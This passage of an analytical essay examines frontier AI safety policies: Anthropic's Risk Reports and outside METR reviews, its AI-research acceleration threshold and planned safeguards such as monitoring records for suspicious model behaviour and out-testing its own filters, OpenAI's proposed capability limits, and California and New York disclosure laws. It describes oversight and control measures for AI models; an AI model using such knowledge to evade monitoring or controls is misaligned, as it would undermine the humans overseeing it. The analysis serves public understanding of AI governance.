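Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing three realistic options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the promise, said so, and disclosed more. They prefer the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

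That defence is more persuasive about honesty than about safety. Even a promise the company will probably break can change its behaviour if breaking it is embarrassing, as Anthropic's experience with its filters against biological weapons suggests. In the game, a promise that raises *q* from 40% to 55% is worth making even though the rival expects it to fail almost half the time.

### Risk Reports and their reviewers

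A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. In it, Anthropic has to explain the threats it considered, how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify that risk. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, must both approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide.

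The reports contain enough detail for outsiders to find faults. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the report didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

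Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case on misalignment from eight claims, so a reviewer can dispute one without rejecting the whole case. METR also reviewed this part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but not the data behind it.

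Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that the trust can request an outside review but had not done so for the August report. He also found it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. The policy has the same gap, which helps explain why it did not require Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, in perhaps its most important release decision of the year.

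### The AI research threshold

The hardest test of the new policy so far came in the autumn of 2026, over a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI was doing the research, and this was likely to make progress faster still.

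Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9² = 81 times. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year (3 × 27 = 81), which is three years of normal gains.

Researchers would have to speed up even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to multiply researchers' output by four to nine to double the rate of progress at first, and perhaps by ten to sustain that pace as easy discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name.

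Anthropic changed the threshold's definition in February, April and July 2026. The July change made the threshold harder to reach by requiring overall progress to speed up, so it isn't enough for AI to make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Narrowing a threshold just before a company may reach it deserves suspicion, but Anthropic still declared this one met four months later.

The August report stated that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. Anthropic's statement was true, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number, and METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15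 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

The measurement is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. METR later estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The policy sets no confidence level, so the same evidence could support concluding that the threshold was met or that it wasn't, as it could for the model that answered 9 of 300 forbidden questions.

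Anthropic warned in its prospectus of 26 October that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on what current models had done. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the company had a stronger legal reason to be accurate there than in a voluntary policy.

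Deciding on the basis of expected progress lets a company act sooner, because measurements of progress arrive after the research that produced it. It also makes the decision harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limits what a company discloses as well as when it releases.

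### What crossing the threshold required

For this threshold, Anthropic planned to:

- pursue ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so
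- publish its progress in Risk Reports, with at least one outside reviewer

Anthropic set a goal of outperforming outside testers with an automated system for attacking its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a dated public goal can speed up work even when it isn't binding.

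The plan doesn't include a pause, but the policy's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer at this threshold should argue strongly that not even a state-backed team could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive couldn't bypass the controls. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

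Anthropic's pause in general releases on 30 November therefore did not follow from the measures planned for the threshold. Its promise to delay when in the lead might have applied, but only if it had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a comparable model. Cotra thinks the evidence published in early November showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If so, the pause came at least several weeks later.

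### OpenAI's clause and its proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept an arrangement closer to Anthropic's old one, with strict safeguards by default and a clause that lets OpenAI lower them. The two companies' clauses depend on different kinds of evidence.

| Policy | What a rival must do before the company may lower its safeguards | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Be about to cause a global catastrophe | AI must be useful in preventing it |
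| Anthropic, 2024 to February 2026 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, since 2025 | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must announce the change, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's |

OpenAI's condition is easier to check because a release is public, whereas a company can always suspect that a rival is about to pass a threshold. But it still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else. If a rival releases a model with almost no safeguards and OpenAI relaxes its own in response, a third company can cite both to justify doing the same.

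In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers instead agree on common limits on how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from being left behind, and wrote that its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

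OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities a model gave to each of the *n* words (or parts of words) that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, perplexity is a single number that two companies could calculate in the same way. They would have to use the same text and keep it out of training, since a model can score well on text it has already seen. Perplexity doesn't show what a model will do after further training, or whether it is trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would need separate tests.

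Common measurements would help in a stag hunt, because each company could see whether the other was waiting. They would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, which also calls for inspection and penalties. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also raise problems under competition law unless governments took part.

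### Duties to publish: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A law can give a company some confidence that its rivals face the same rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If it breaks its framework or misleads the public about its compliance, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

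California law makes some promises enforceable, but the company still chooses what to promise. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects enforcement has a reason to write vague conditions, because the attorney general would struggle to prove that safeguards weren't "sufficient". Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

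The penalty is also small compared with the value of a launch. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company gains $100 million by releasing instead of waiting. A fine of $1 million reduces that gain by 1%, and California would need to prove more than 100 violations to make waiting more profitable. But a finding that a company broke its own safety rules might cost it much more than the fine in lost customers or later lawsuits.

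New York's legislature first passed a stronger rule. Its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and follows California's approach. Developers must publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

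Anthropic counts these laws among its policy's successes because its framework and others like it helped inform them. The laws make it riskier for a company to quietly ignore its own rules, but neither requires an official to approve a model before release or sets a common level of acceptable risk. Two companies that publish and follow weak frameworks can both comply while releasing the faulty models in the game.

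### Powers to block

The strongest intervention in the United States came from the federal government, which had published no conditions for models to meet. Until 2026, the government relied mainly on agreements that let its scientists test companies' models before release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before launch. The order explicitly did not require a licence, so a company could in principle refuse access and still release its model.

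On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced the company to withdraw both. The models returned on 1 July. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for forced withdrawal. OpenAI also agreed to a government request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the combined result as a licensing system in practice.

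The power to block a release can change companies' incentives more than a small fine, because a company gains nothing from a model it can't sell. But the power has to apply to both companies. If the government stops only A, A gets its worst result, earning 3 while B releases and earns 9. Officials who decide case by case may stop B too, but A can't count on it.

Developers also can't prepare for a condition that nobody has published, and a team that fears an unexplained order may spend the months before launch lobbying instead of building safeguards. The EU's AI Act comes closer to combining the two approaches, because companies set their own criteria in advance and the European Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Even under the Act, a careful developer may face a rival with a looser release gate.
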